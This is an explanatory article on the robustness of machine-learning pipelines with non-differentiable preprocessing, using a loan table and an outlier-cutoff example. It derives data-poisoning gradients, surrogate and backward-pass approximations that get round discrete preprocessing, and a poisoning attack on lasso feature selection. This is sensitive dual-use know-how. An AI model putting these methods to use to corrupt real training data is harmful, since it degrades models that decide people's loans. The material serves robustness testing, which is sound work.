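# Robustness of machine-learning pipelines with non-differentiable preprocessing

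## Pipelines, preprocessing steps and the ways training data go wrong

A machine-learning pipeline is the whole procedure that turns a raw training set into a trained model. Before training, preprocessing steps prepare the data. In tables of loans, patients or customers, these steps typically fill in missing values, remove rows that look wrong and choose which columns the model may use. Many of these steps are non-differentiable. A slight change in the data can leave their output unchanged or make it jump, and in either case there is no usable gradient for tracing the effect of the change. Studying a pipeline's robustness means determining how much the trained model can degrade when something is wrong with the training data, whether through sabotage or ordinary error.

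Whole pipelines matter because deployed systems are pipelines, in which the trained model receives only what the earlier steps pass on. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

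### A loan table, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay, and its training set holds eight past loans, far too few for real use. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Loan | Income | Debt | Years in job | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 42 | 6 | 9 | yes |
| 3 | – | 14 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 36 | 12 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 28 | 18 | 2 | no |
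| 6 | 400 | 8 | 6 | yes |
| 7 | 34 | 9 | 5 | yes |
| 8 | 26 | 16 | 7 | no |

Loan 3 has no income on record. The 400 in loan 6 is a typing error for 40, which nobody at the bank has noticed.

The first step is imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates. The bank uses mean imputation, so it replaces loan 3's missing income with the average of the seven recorded incomes, 85.1.

The next step, outlier removal, discards rows that a rule marks as unusual. The bank's rule discards any loan whose income is more than two standard deviations from the column's mean. The mean is 85.1 and the standard deviation is 120.3, so the upper cutoff is about 326 and the rule discards loan 6.

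In the next step, feature selection, the bank chooses which input columns ("features") the model can use. It keeps the two that correlate most strongly with repayment, whether positively or negatively. Over the seven remaining loans, the correlations are −0.86 for debt, 0.36 for years in job and −0.28 for income, so the bank drops income. It then trains a classifier, such as a logistic regression, on the other two columns.

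If the clerk had typed 40, the average would have been 33.7 and no row would have crossed the cutoffs. The correlation with repayment would have been 0.66 for income and 0.40 for years in job, so the bank would have kept debt and income. One extra zero in one cell gave another applicant a false income, removed a good row and replaced one of the model's columns. The outlier rule caught the typing error, but only after it had changed the average.

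All three steps are fitted, meaning that the pipeline computes their settings from the training data. At prediction time, the pipeline still uses the imputation value, the choice of columns and the model's coefficients. An applicant who leaves the income field blank next year also gets 85.1, even if typical incomes have changed by then. The pipeline no longer uses the outlier cutoff, because outlier removal normally applies only to training rows; a new applicant needs an answer however unusual the application is. *Usage of pipeline embedding samplers*, a guide to the imbalanced-ensemble Python library for data with rare classes, explains that the library runs steps that add or remove rows while fitting the pipeline and disables them when making predictions.

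To measure how good the model is, the bank uses other loans with known outcomes, which it set aside before fitting the preprocessing steps or the model. It passes them through the stored steps and computes a test score. This may be accuracy, the share of correct answers, or AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Preprocessing the data before setting the test rows aside can inflate the score. *Common pitfalls*, part of the manual for scikit-learn, another Python library, demonstrates this with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random yes/no labels, so that there is nothing to learn. When the selection step picks the 25 best columns from all the rows before they are split into training and test rows, the model reaches a test accuracy of 0.76. When the split comes first, accuracy is 0.5. Both runs use the same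 type of model, so the whole apparent gain came from the preprocessing step.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents the pipeline as a function 𝒜 that takes a training set D and returns a model h = 𝒜(D). The test score is Ψ(h, D_test), where higher is better. 𝒜 also includes any post-processing after training, such as adjusting the approval threshold. Robustness then concerns how Ψ changes when D changes and the bank reruns all of 𝒜.

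### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

The bank's correlation rule is a filter, a method of feature selection that scores columns without training a model. Filters take little compute, but many score each column separately, so they can discard columns that are informative only in combination.

A wrapper tests subsets of columns with an actual model and keeps the subset that scores best. The bank could try all seven non-empty subsets of three columns, but thirty columns have more than a billion, so practical wrappers search greedily. They start with the best single column and keep adding whichever column helps most until no addition helps.

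Embedded methods select columns during training. The standard example is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. As the penalty grows, more coefficients become exactly zero, which removes their columns from the model. Preprocessing and training are hard to separate here, but analysts often use a lasso only to pick columns and then train a different model on them, in which case the lasso is a preprocessing step.

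### Missing entries, wrong labels, absent rows

The typing error in loan 6 is an isolated accident. Errors that follow a pattern are usually more dangerous, because they do not average out as the table grows.

The mask is a table that records the pattern of missing values, with 1 for each observed value and 0 for each missing one. Loan 3 has the mask row 0, 1, 1 because the first of its three features is missing. Statisticians classify missingness by what the mask depends on. Let R be the mask, X_obs the observed values and X_mis the unobserved values.

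- Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when P(R | X_obs, X_mis) = P(R), so that no value in the table, seen or unseen, affects the gaps. The bank's scanner skips an income field now and then.
- They are missing at random (MAR), a misleading name, when P(R | X_obs, X_mis) = P(R | X_obs). The bank asks everyone with up to five years in the same job for their income, but only a random half of those with more, and years in job is on record for everybody.
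- They are missing not at random (MNAR) when the mask still depends on unobserved information after the observed data are taken into account. Applicants with low incomes prefer to leave the field blank.

Under MCAR, the average of the recorded incomes is a fair estimate of the average of all incomes. Under MAR, that average may be off, but the bank can correct it by comparing applicants with similar job histories. Under MNAR, the recorded incomes are too high on average, mean imputation fills every gap with that inflated average, and the bank can't correct the error using the table alone. The bank also can't tell from the table whether it faces MAR or MNAR, because that depends on the missing values.

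Labels can go missing in the same way. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the chance that a repayment outcome is missing depends on the borrower's demographic group and on the outcome itself. In one setting, each minority applicant with one particular outcome has a 95% chance of having that outcome deleted, and all other records stay intact.

Zhu and colleagues examined how often gaps in data follow a pattern. They took 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns and tried to predict from the other columns which entries would be missing. In 91% of the incomplete columns, the predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that are predicted; 1 is perfect). This is good evidence against assuming MCAR by default, but it is weaker for mostly empty columns, because always predicting a gap scores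 0.95 when nine-tenths of the entries are missing. The result also cannot show how much of the missingness is MNAR, because MAR would also make gaps predictable from the recorded columns.

A label error is a wrong value in the column the model learns to predict, such as a repaid loan that the bank recorded as a default. Random label errors mostly add noise. But if the wrongly recorded defaults are concentrated in one group of borrowers, the model learns to underestimate how often that group repays.

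Selection bias occurs when whole rows are missing for reasons related to their content. Lenders face it constantly because they learn whether a loan was repaid only for people they lent to. In a medical example from Zhu and colleagues, a computer fault in a gynaecological ward drops some female patients from the data. The pipeline can also turn missing entries into selection bias. Complete-case analysis discards every row that has a gap, so if low earners leave the income field blank, a bank trains on a table with too few low earners. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues discuss this method alongside mean imputation in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*.

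### Attackers, plausible errors and budgets

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change the trained model. A bank may worry about an opponent, such as a data supplier or a ring of fraudulent applicants, or it may want to know the worst that ordinary errors could do. In both cases, the problem is to find the altered training set D̃, among those allowed, that minimises Ψ(𝒜(D̃), D_test). This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains another one, because evaluating each D̃ requires training a model on it.

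Poisoning and ordinary data-quality errors differ in which D̃ should be allowed. Zhu and colleagues point out that poisoners usually try to escape detection and don't need their changes to resemble real data-quality problems. Zhu and colleagues' search tool, SAVAGE, instead looks for the most harmful error among those its user considers realistic, such as gaps concentrated in one age group. The answer therefore depends on the user's judgement, and if the set of plausible errors is badly chosen, the worst case can be too mild or too alarming.

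Deliberate and accidental damage to training data may look the same. The attacker that Koyuncu and colleagues study only hides existing entries, without changing values or adding rows. The gaps can pass for values that are naturally missing not at random (MNAR), so a bank that found them would not know whether an attack or a badly designed form had caused them.

EU law covers both errors and attacks. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers attacks, explicitly including data poisoning. The bank's model would fall under these rules, since the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and leaves robustness to be measured by benchmarks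 that the Commission is to encourage.

Any claim about an attack needs to specify three things, beginning with what the attacker knows. For missing-data attacks, Koyuncu and colleagues call a setting white-box if the attacker knows how the modeller handles missing values and what form of model the modeller will fit, and black-box if the attacker knows neither. Separately, the attacker may have the full training set, part of it or only similar data. The phrase "black-box search" refers instead to a search that runs the pipeline and uses its output, without gradients. SAVAGE searches this way, so it requires extensive access to rerun the pipeline for every candidate error and score the result on test data.

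Attackers also differ in what they can change. They may have several powers, such as altering entries, flipping labels, inserting or deleting rows, and hiding values, but having one does not always mean having the others. If a source signs its records cryptographically, for example, a supplier cannot forge them but can still withhold some, which is one of the situations Koyuncu and colleagues consider. Attackers' aims vary as well. Some want lower accuracy overall, others want a wrong answer for one particular applicant, and others want a model with chosen properties that still passes a routine accuracy check.

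Finally, the budget is the share of training rows or entries that the attacker may change, add or hide. The percentage depends heavily on which unit is counted. The typing error in the loan table affects one of 24 feature entries, or 4.2%, but one of eight rows, or 12.5%. In a table with 100 columns, the gap would be far wider. Budgets also differ in how they are enforced. Zhu and colleagues allow a cap on the expected share of corrupted rows. Koyuncu and colleagues add the expected share of hidden entries to the attacker's objective as a penalty, so the optimisation determines the amount of missingness. A 10% budget may therefore describe attackers of very different strength in different papers.

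Instead of changing the training data, as in the cases above, an attacker can tamper with the input to a finished model. For example, an applicant might slightly understate their debt to get just under an approval threshold. Paragraph 5 of Article 15 lists such inputs, known as adversarial examples, separately from data poisoning. They don't change the pipeline's settings, so the imputation value is still 85.1 and the columns are still debt and years in job. Changing the training data does change these settings, which affects how the pipeline treats every later applicant.

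## Why gradients fail at preprocessing steps, and what can replace them

An attacker who wants to poison a training set can change it in a huge number of ways, and usually chooses among them using a gradient. The gradient gives, for each number in the training set, how fast the attacker's objective rises as that number increases. The attacker shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that helps, retrains the model and repeats. For a table with a million entries, testing entries one at a time would take a million retrainings, whereas one gradient covers them all. But Zhu and colleagues observe that most poisoning methods rely on gradients and become ineffective when the pipeline includes non-differentiable preprocessing. The problem is one factor in the chain rule, the derivative of the preprocessing step.

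### The gradient of a poisoning attack

Let T be the preprocessing, which turns the raw training set D into a prepared table Z = T(D). Training then picks the model parameters θ that minimise a training loss L, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels:

θ(D) = argmin_θ L(θ, T(D))

Among the training sets that the budget allows, the attacker looks for the one with the highest loss on test data:

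max_D L_test(θ(D))

This is the bilevel problem again, with a loss to raise instead of a score Ψ to lower. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's objective is a product of three factors:

dL_test/dD = (dL_test/dθ) · (dθ/dZ) · (dT/dD)

The first factor, the response of the test loss to the model's parameters, is routine. The middle one looks harder, because θ is the result of an optimisation and usually has no formula. The implicit function theorem gets around this. At the minimum, the slope of the training loss with respect to θ is zero, so ∇_θ L(θ(Z), Z) = 0. If Z changes slightly and the model retrains, the slope is zero at the new minimum too. Differentiating the equation with respect to Z therefore gives

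H · (dθ/dZ) + ∂_Z ∇_θ L = 0, and so dθ/dZ = −H⁻¹ · ∂_Z ∇_θ L

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The theorem requires ∇_θ L to be continuously differentiable and H to be invertible. A logistic regression with a squared penalty on its coefficients meets both conditions.

The simplest case is the mean of n numbers z_1, …, z_n, which is a model with one parameter, the θ that minimises ½ Σ(θ − z_i)². Here H = n and ∂_{z_i} ∇_θ L = −1, so dθ/dz_i = 1/n. This is correct, since raising one number by 1 raises the mean by 1/n.

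The last factor, dT/dD, describes how the prepared table changes with the raw one. If it is zero, missing or wrong, the product is useless, however well the attacker knows the model.

### Preprocessing with an exact derivative

Some preprocessing causes no difficulty. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) works out the full product for ordinary least-squares regression after three transformations: adding a column of ones for the intercept, adding powers of a feature, and turning a time series into a table. The attacker minimises ½‖θ − θ_target‖² to bring the model's parameters θ close to a chosen target, θ_target.

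The time series is the interesting case. Suppose the owner of a company is selling it to a buyer who forecasts profits from the two previous quarters. The owner can move sales from one quarter to another. From six quarterly profits a, b, c, d, e, f, the buyer builds this table:

| Profit to predict | One quarter earlier | Two quarters earlier |
|---|---|---|
| c | b | a |
| d | c | b |
| e | d | c |
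| f | e | d |

Changing c alters three of the four rows, because c appears once as the value to predict and twice as a feature. An attack formula that covers only features or only labels can't account for this change. Every cell is a copy of one profit, so dT/dD is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones, with three ones in the column for c, and it is exact for any data. If the buyer then adds a column of ones, the attacker also multiplies by that step's derivative.

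Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 simulated series of 100 values, with a forecaster that uses seven earlier values. They capped the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the summed squared changes) rather than the share of rows or entries changed. For the nearest targets, the attacker's loss is 0.84 before any attack, going by its definition. The attack reduced it to an average of 0.39 with a cap of 0.25, and to 0.29 with a cap of 2. The loss rose surprisingly fast for more distant targets, which they could not explain. They did not test the attack on real data.

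The derivation is more useful than these numbers. It shows that preprocessing doesn't in itself block a gradient attack, and that an attacker can combine any learners and transformations as long as each one is differentiable. Outlier cutoffs and column selection are not differentiable.

### Four obstacles, and two practical ones

Kinks, where the output is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, are the mildest obstacle. For example, the median of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and a sixth number x is the average of the two middle values. It is 1.5 while x is below 1, rises by half a unit per unit of x between 1 and 3, and then stays at 2.5, so its slope drops from ½ to 0 at x = 3. The lasso's penalty has a similar kink where a coefficient w is zero, because the slope of |w| switches there from −1 to 1. At a kink, an attacker can use any slope between those on either side, which for a convex function such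 as |w| is called a subgradient. For the lasso, *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) uses the one subgradient that the conditions for an optimum allow.

Jumps do more harm, because the derivative can exist and still miss the change. An outlier rule gives each row a 1 (keep) or a 0 (discard). As a function of the row's value, this has slope zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where the slope is undefined. Selecting the top k columns works the same way. In the loan table, the bank dropped income. Slightly changing any income doesn't change that choice, and the model doesn't use incomes, so dT/dD is zero for the whole income column. An attacker who followed the gradient would leave incomes alone, even though changing loan 6's income from 400 to 40 would alter both the rows and the columns that reach the model.

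With discrete inputs, no small change exists in the first place. Mean imputation shows the difference well, because it is smooth in one input and not in the other. If m_i is the mask entry for the value x_i, the fill-in value is

μ = Σ m_i x_i / Σ m_i

Raising any observed income by 1 raises μ by one over the number of observed incomes, which is 1/7 in the loan table, so mean imputation is smooth in the observed values. But a mask entry can only switch between 0 and 1. If the bank also lost the income of 400, the fill-in value would fall from 85.1 to 32.7 in one step. Although an income in a real table is either missing or observed, the formula also accepts values like m_i = 0.5, so attacks on missing data can use smooth stand-ins for the mask.

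Categories and class labels have the same problem, and trying every possible change soon becomes impractical. The loan table has 23 recorded feature entries, so there are 1,771 ways to hide three of them. In a table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to hide 1% of the entries. When features take only whole-number values, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attacker use the gradient as a heuristic to pick out a few promising changes, then compute the objective for each.

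Fitted steps are a separate problem, since they may have a perfectly good derivative that involves the whole table. Standardising a column subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, so that z_i = (x_i − μ)/σ. Both settings depend on every row. The derivative of row i's standardised value with respect to row j's raw value is

dz_i/dx_j = (δ_ij − 1/n − z_i z_j / n) / σ

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. An attack that treats the fitted settings as constants keeps only the δ_ij/σ. For one row among thousands the other terms are tiny, but there are thousands of them, one for each row that shifts. The pipeline also applies its stored settings, such as the bank's fill-in value, to test data. If s(D) stands for those settings, the attacker's objective is really L_test(θ(D), s(D)), and its gradient needs the extra term (∂L_test/∂s) · (ds/dD).

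Even when a preprocessing step is mathematically differentiable, the software may not compute its gradient. Automatic differentiation tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by tracking each operation. *DiffPrep* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that these tools usually require all the computations to be differentiable and written in the tool's own framework. A preprocessing step from an ordinary data library returns only numbers, without the record of operations needed to compute a gradient.

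Randomness can also make gradients unstable. Pipelines may draw random subsamples, fill in missing values with random draws or start training from random parameters, so two runs on identical data can give different results. An attacker can fix the random seed to get a stable gradient, but the resulting attack may work only for that seed.

### An outlier cutoff worked by hand

A very small pipeline shows how a jump affects an attack. The training data are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and a number x that the attacker chooses, so the budget is one row in six. The pipeline computes the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the points' distances from their median. It removes every point more than three median absolute deviations from the median, then "trains" by taking the mean of the remaining points. The attacker wants the mean to be as high as possible.

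For any x of 5 or more, the median is 2.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and x − 2.5, so the median absolute deviation is 1.5 and the upper cutoff is 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 7. For x from 5 to 7, the filter keeps all six points and the mean is (10 + x)/6, which reaches 2.83 at x = 7. Above 7 the filter removes x, and the mean drops to 2.

Suppose the attacker starts at x = 10, only three units from the best answer. The mean is 2 there and at every nearby point, so the slope is zero and gradient ascent stops.

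One remedy is to freeze the filter's decisions by fixing the active set, meaning the rows and columns that the pipeline currently keeps, and differentiating everything else. At x = 6, all six points are in the active set and the slope is exactly 1/6, so ascent from there reaches the optimum if the attacker adds the constraint x ≤ 7. At x = 10, x is outside the active set, so the slope is still zero. Freezing gives exact slopes as long as the decisions stay the same, but no information about what would happen if they changed.

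It also goes wrong if the attacker treats settings as fixed when the attack can change them. If the attacker has two points instead of one, both at 5 or above, the median rises to 3, the median absolute deviation to 2 and the cutoff to 9. An attacker who still used the old cutoff of 7 would put both points there and get a mean of 3.43. With both at 9, the filter still keeps them and the mean is 4. Recomputing the cutoff after each step helps, but the slope still omits the points' effect on the cutoff.

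Another remedy is to replace the filter's yes-or-no decision with a soft weight. Hold the cutoff at 7 and give x the weight w = sigmoid(7 − x) = 1/(1 + e^(x−7)), which is close to 1 far below the cutoff, ½ at the cutoff and close to 0 far above it. The mean becomes

M(x) = (10 + w·x) / (5 + w)

At x = 10 the weight is 0.05 and the slope of M is −0.06, so ascent now moves x back towards the cutoff. But it goes too far, because the weight is already falling at values of x well below 7. M peaks at about x = 6.06, where the mean in the real pipeline is only 2.68.

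A sharper sigmoid reduces this error but weakens the signal. With the weight sigmoid((7 − x)/0.1), the peak moves to x = 6.64, where the true mean is 2.77. But the slope at x = 10 shrinks to about −10⁻¹², so the attacker again has practically no gradient to follow. A common compromise is to start with a soft sigmoid and sharpen it during the search.

The same idea works for other steps. Column selection can give each column a weight that grows with its score, and a mask can hold probabilities instead of zeros and ones. In each case the attacker optimises a surrogate that trains on fractional rows, columns or entries, which the real pipeline never does. The surrogate can also show damage that doesn't occur in the real pipeline. At x = 7.5, the original soft version predicts a mean of 2.39, but the real filter discards the point, leaving a mean of 2. An attacker must therefore rerun the real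 pipeline before claiming a result.

A filter that keeps points at random differs from one that gives them soft weights, even though the formulas look alike. Suppose the pipeline estimates its cutoff from a random subsample, so that the cutoff varies from run to run and the filter keeps x with probability sigmoid(7 − x). The mean averaged over many runs is then a smooth function of x, with a slope of −0.05 at x = 10. Averaging the slopes of individual runs gives +0.008, which has the wrong sign, because each run has slope 1/6 if the filter keeps x and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging gradients works if every run is smooth, but if runs contain jumps, the attacker has to estimate the slope from the outputs of repeated runs.

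### Smoothing only the backward pass

Automatic differentiation computes the output in a forward pass, then multiplies the derivatives of the steps in a backward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the real, non-differentiable step in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass. The paper used it to attack image classifiers with adversarial examples rather than poisoned training data, but the method works for any chain of steps.

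In the simplest version, the backward pass treats the step as if it did nothing. If a defence compresses an image as a JPEG before classifying it, for example, a slope of 1 is a fair approximation because the compressed image is almost the same as the original. The approximation is poor for an outlier filter because it fails for exactly those points that the filter removes. At x = 10, treating the filter as if it kept every point gives a slope of +1/6, which sends x even further away.

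The sigmoid's slope works better. The forward pass uses the filter's real weight for x, which is 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the slope of sigmoid(7 − x). At x = 10, the estimated slope is −0.07. With small steps, x moves back past the cutoff and settles near 6.83, where the true mean is 2.81, just short of the best possible 2.83. Using the sigmoid in both passes gave only 2.68.

Athalye and colleagues found a similar difference in their experiments. Against one defence, using the smooth function in both passes didn't work at all, and against another it was many times less effective than using it only in the backward pass. But when the smooth function is used only in the backward pass, the gradient comes from a different function than the one used in the forward pass. Each update is therefore slightly off, so the attack often needs more iterations and may not improve the real objective.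 The attacker also has to find a smooth function that resembles the preprocessing step, which is easy for a single cutoff but harder for a search over subsets of columns.

### Differentiable preprocessing search

Soft weights can represent the choice of preprocessing steps as well as the decisions inside them. DiffPrep, from Li and colleagues, uses them this way to find a good pipeline for a given table, rather than to attack one. It applies gradients to preprocessing about as extensively as any work discussed here, and it runs into the same obstacles.

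For each column, DiffPrep has a menu of operators for each type of step. Imputation may use the mean, median or mode, and other menus cover normalisation, outliers and discretisation (sorting values into bins). An ordinary pipeline picks one operator from each menu. DiffPrep applies all of them and takes a weighted average. If f_ij is operator j on menu i and x_{i−1} is the value that comes out of the previous step, then

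x_i = Σ_j β_ij f_ij(x_{i−1}), with β_ij = exp(τ_ij) / Σ_k exp(τ_ik)

The second formula, the softmax, makes the weights β positive and makes them sum to 1. The parameters τ can take any value, so the search can adjust them by gradient descent. In the version that also chooses the order of the steps, an additional table of weights specifies how much of each type of step goes in each position. DiffPrep repeatedly rescales the table's rows and columns until each sums to 1, which is called Sinkhorn normalisation.

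Choosing τ is itself a bilevel problem. The outer problem is to minimise the loss on validation data, which are rows set aside to compare pipelines. The inner problem is to train the model on the prepared training data. DiffPrep avoids complete retraining after each change by using a single training step,

w′ = w − η ∇_w L_train

where w are the model's current parameters and η is the step size, and treats w′ as if it were the fully trained model. This is much cheaper than solving the inner problem, but it captures only the model's immediate response to a change in the pipeline.

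The operators themselves are black boxes. To get a slope, DiffPrep runs each operator slightly above and slightly below the current value and divides the difference in output by the distance:

df/dx ≈ (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

DiffPrep then adds two terms to the forward formula that cancel each other, so the output stays the same. The backward pass treats one term as a constant and gets the numerical slope from the other. Like the method of Athalye and colleagues, this separates the forward computation from the slope that the backward pass uses. Because each step's input shifts as the weights change, DiffPrep also refits the operators at every iteration on a small random batch of rows.

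Li and colleagues compared DiffPrep with five other ways of choosing a pipeline on 18 public datasets, using logistic regression as the model. They tested two versions of DiffPrep, one with a fixed order of steps and one with a learned order. Taking the better version on each dataset, DiffPrep had the best test accuracy on 15 of the 18, by up to 6.6 percentage points. With a small neural network instead of logistic regression, it was best on 10. The fixed-order version took about ten times as long as training once with a default pipeline, and about half as long as trying 20 random pipelines.

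These results are good evidence that rough gradients can guide a choice between pipelines, but weaker evidence that they could guide an attack. DiffPrep's search changes the pipeline's weights, while a poisoner has to change the input data. The backward pass also produces gradients for the intermediate values, and an attacker could try to carry them back to the raw table, but four things would be missing.

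First, the soft pipeline differs from the one a bank would normally run. The recorded incomes have a mean of 85.1 and a median of 34, so with weights of 0.6 on the mean and 0.4 on the median, loan 3's missing income would become 64.7. An ordinary pipeline would fill in either the mean or the median. Li and colleagues attribute part of DiffPrep's accuracy to these mixtures, which give it more options than a choice of single operators.

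Estimating slopes numerically also doesn't smooth out jumps. Suppose an operator replaces values above 7 with 2 and leaves other values unchanged. With ε = 0.01, the numerical slope is 1 at x = 6.98, about −250 at x = 7 and 0 at x = 7.02. The jump affects the estimate only when x is within about 0.01 of 7, and there it makes the slope extremely large in magnitude.

DiffPrep's gradient also leaves out the effect of fitting, because it is computed with the operator's fitted settings held constant. It therefore misses how changing one row can shift a fitted mean or cutoff and so alter the processed values of all the other rows. When the goal is to choose a pipeline, refitting at each iteration keeps the settings current, but a poisoning attack may rely on the effect that the gradient omits.

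Finally, DiffPrep considers only operators that turn one number into another. It must therefore return some value for a suspected outlier and cannot discard the row. It also cannot drop whole columns. Removing rows and removing columns are the steps that changed most in the loan example.

### Why a failed gradient attack is no evidence of robustness

In the cutoff example, gradient ascent from x = 10 never moves because the slope there is zero, so the mean stays at its clean value of 2. A tester who ran only this attack would report that the pipeline had withstood it, although x = 7 raises the mean to 2.83. The filter does offer some protection, because without it an attacker could make the mean arbitrarily high with a single huge x, but the failed attack doesn't show how much.

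Research on image classifiers made this mistake on a large scale. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design leaves an attacker without useful gradients. They distinguish three types, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has adopted. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because a preprocessing step is non-differentiable. Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences, and exploding or vanishing gradients arise in very long computations.

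Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed to work around these gradients broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Several of these defences were preprocessing steps. One group of five transformations included JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, and the strongest had kept accuracy above 60% under the attacks in the original evaluation. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by using a smooth backward pass and, where the transformation was random, averaging over random draws. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but averaging over such choices lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

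Thermometer encoding is the closest parallel to tabular preprocessing, because it resembles sorting a column into bins. It turns each pixel's brightness into a row of yes/no values, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks could not handle such codes, so they built a special attack and trained the model to resist it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the model kept 80% accuracy when this attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

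Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy. When they replaced the steps with a smooth ramp in the backward pass, accuracy fell to 30%. A model with similar training but no thermometer encoding kept 47% under their attacks. The encoded model was therefore less robust, though it had looked more so, because its training had prepared it only for a weak attack. The original evaluation already contained a sign of this problem. Images crafted against a different model, without access to the encoded one, had cut accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the 80% under the attack that did have access.

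The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both trained the model on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them. When a gradient attack fails against a model with usable gradients, that is at least some evidence that the defence works, though far from proof. As they point out, a single successful attack shows that a defence fails, so proving that it holds means ruling out every attack.

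None of these experiments involved poisoned training data or tabular data, so we can't use the seven-out-of-nine figure to estimate how many pipelines would falsely appear robust. The reasoning still applies because it is about the search for an attack, not the kind of data. The damage an attack does when the tester reruns the real pipeline is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a failed attack gives a lower bound of zero.

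Some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list also apply here. A gradient attack is suspect if random changes do more damage with the same budget, or if a larger budget does no more damage. The cutoff example shows both signs. Half the values of x between 0 and 10 give a mean above 2, so a few random guesses would almost certainly beat the gradient. If the attacker starts with two points at 10 instead of one, the filter removes both and the slope is still zero.

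## Poisoning feature selection

Some attacks on feature selection use gradients, even though an attacker usually can't learn from gradients which columns a pipeline will keep. These attacks work on embedded methods, such as the lasso, which choose columns by training a linear model. The selector's output is the solution to that training problem, so an attacker can use the implicit function theorem to compute how it changes with the data. Attacks on filters work differently because filters don't train a model.

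### An attack on the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net

Xiao and colleagues attacked three embedded methods that fit a linear function f(x) = w·x + b to n training rows. All three minimise

(1/n) Σ ½(f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ Ω(w)

where y_i is the label of row i, Ω is a penalty on the coefficients w, and λ sets its strength. Ridge regression replaces the lasso's sum of absolute coefficients with half the sum of their squares, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The elastic net is a weighted mixture, with weight ρ on the lasso's penalty and 1 − ρ on ridge's. To get exactly k columns from any of them, the analyst keeps the k columns with the largest absolute coefficients.

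The attacker adds a row x_c with a given label and chooses its feature values to maximise

W = (1/m) Σ ½(f(x̂_j) − ŷ_j)² + λ Ω(w)

The sum is over m clean rows that the attacker has, which may be the real training set or a substitute from the same source. The sum excludes the row x_c because it won't be in the test data. x_c affects W only through w and b, which come from training on the clean rows and x_c together.

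The gradient of W needs the slope of the penalty, r. For the lasso, the entry r_k is 1 or −1 if the column is selected, and a subgradient between the two if its coefficient w_k is zero. The conditions for an optimum determine which subgradient to use. At the minimum of the training problem,

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i + λ r = 0, and so r = −(1/λn) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i

Once the model is trained, the attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, which leaves only one possible r.

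For a lasso with a single column, if the column and the label are standardised and have a correlation of c, the condition becomes w − c + λr = 0. With λ = 0.2, a correlation of 0.3 gives w = 0.1 and r = 1, so the lasso keeps the column. A correlation of 0.15 gives w = 0 and r = 0.75, so the lasso drops it. The closer a dropped column's r is to 1 or −1, the closer the column is to being selected.

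The attacker also needs to know how w and b respond when x_c moves. Xiao and colleagues assume that the optimality conditions continue to hold as it does, and differentiate them. Let C be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the training rows, μ the average row and I the identity matrix. The result is a linear system:

(C + λv) · ∂w/∂x_c + μ · ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n) [x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c) I]

μᵀ · ∂w/∂x_c + ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n) wᵀ

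The term v, the derivative of r with respect to w, is I for ridge regression, (1 − ρ)I for the elastic net and zero for the lasso. Solving the system gives the rate at which each coefficient changes with each feature value in the poison row.

This derivation is only local, and for the lasso it fails when a column enters or leaves the model. Setting v to zero treats r as fixed while w changes. That is true of a selected column, whose r is 1 or −1, but for a dropped column w stays at zero while r changes. The system is therefore exact only if the attacker restricts it to the selected columns, and only until that set changes. In the one-column example, raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.19 has no effect on w. Raising it to 0.21 brings the column into the model, and w then rises one for one with the correlation.

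The coefficient has only a kink at 0.2, but the decision to keep or drop the column jumps there. If a bank uses the lasso to pick columns and then trains a different model on them, its final model can change abruptly.

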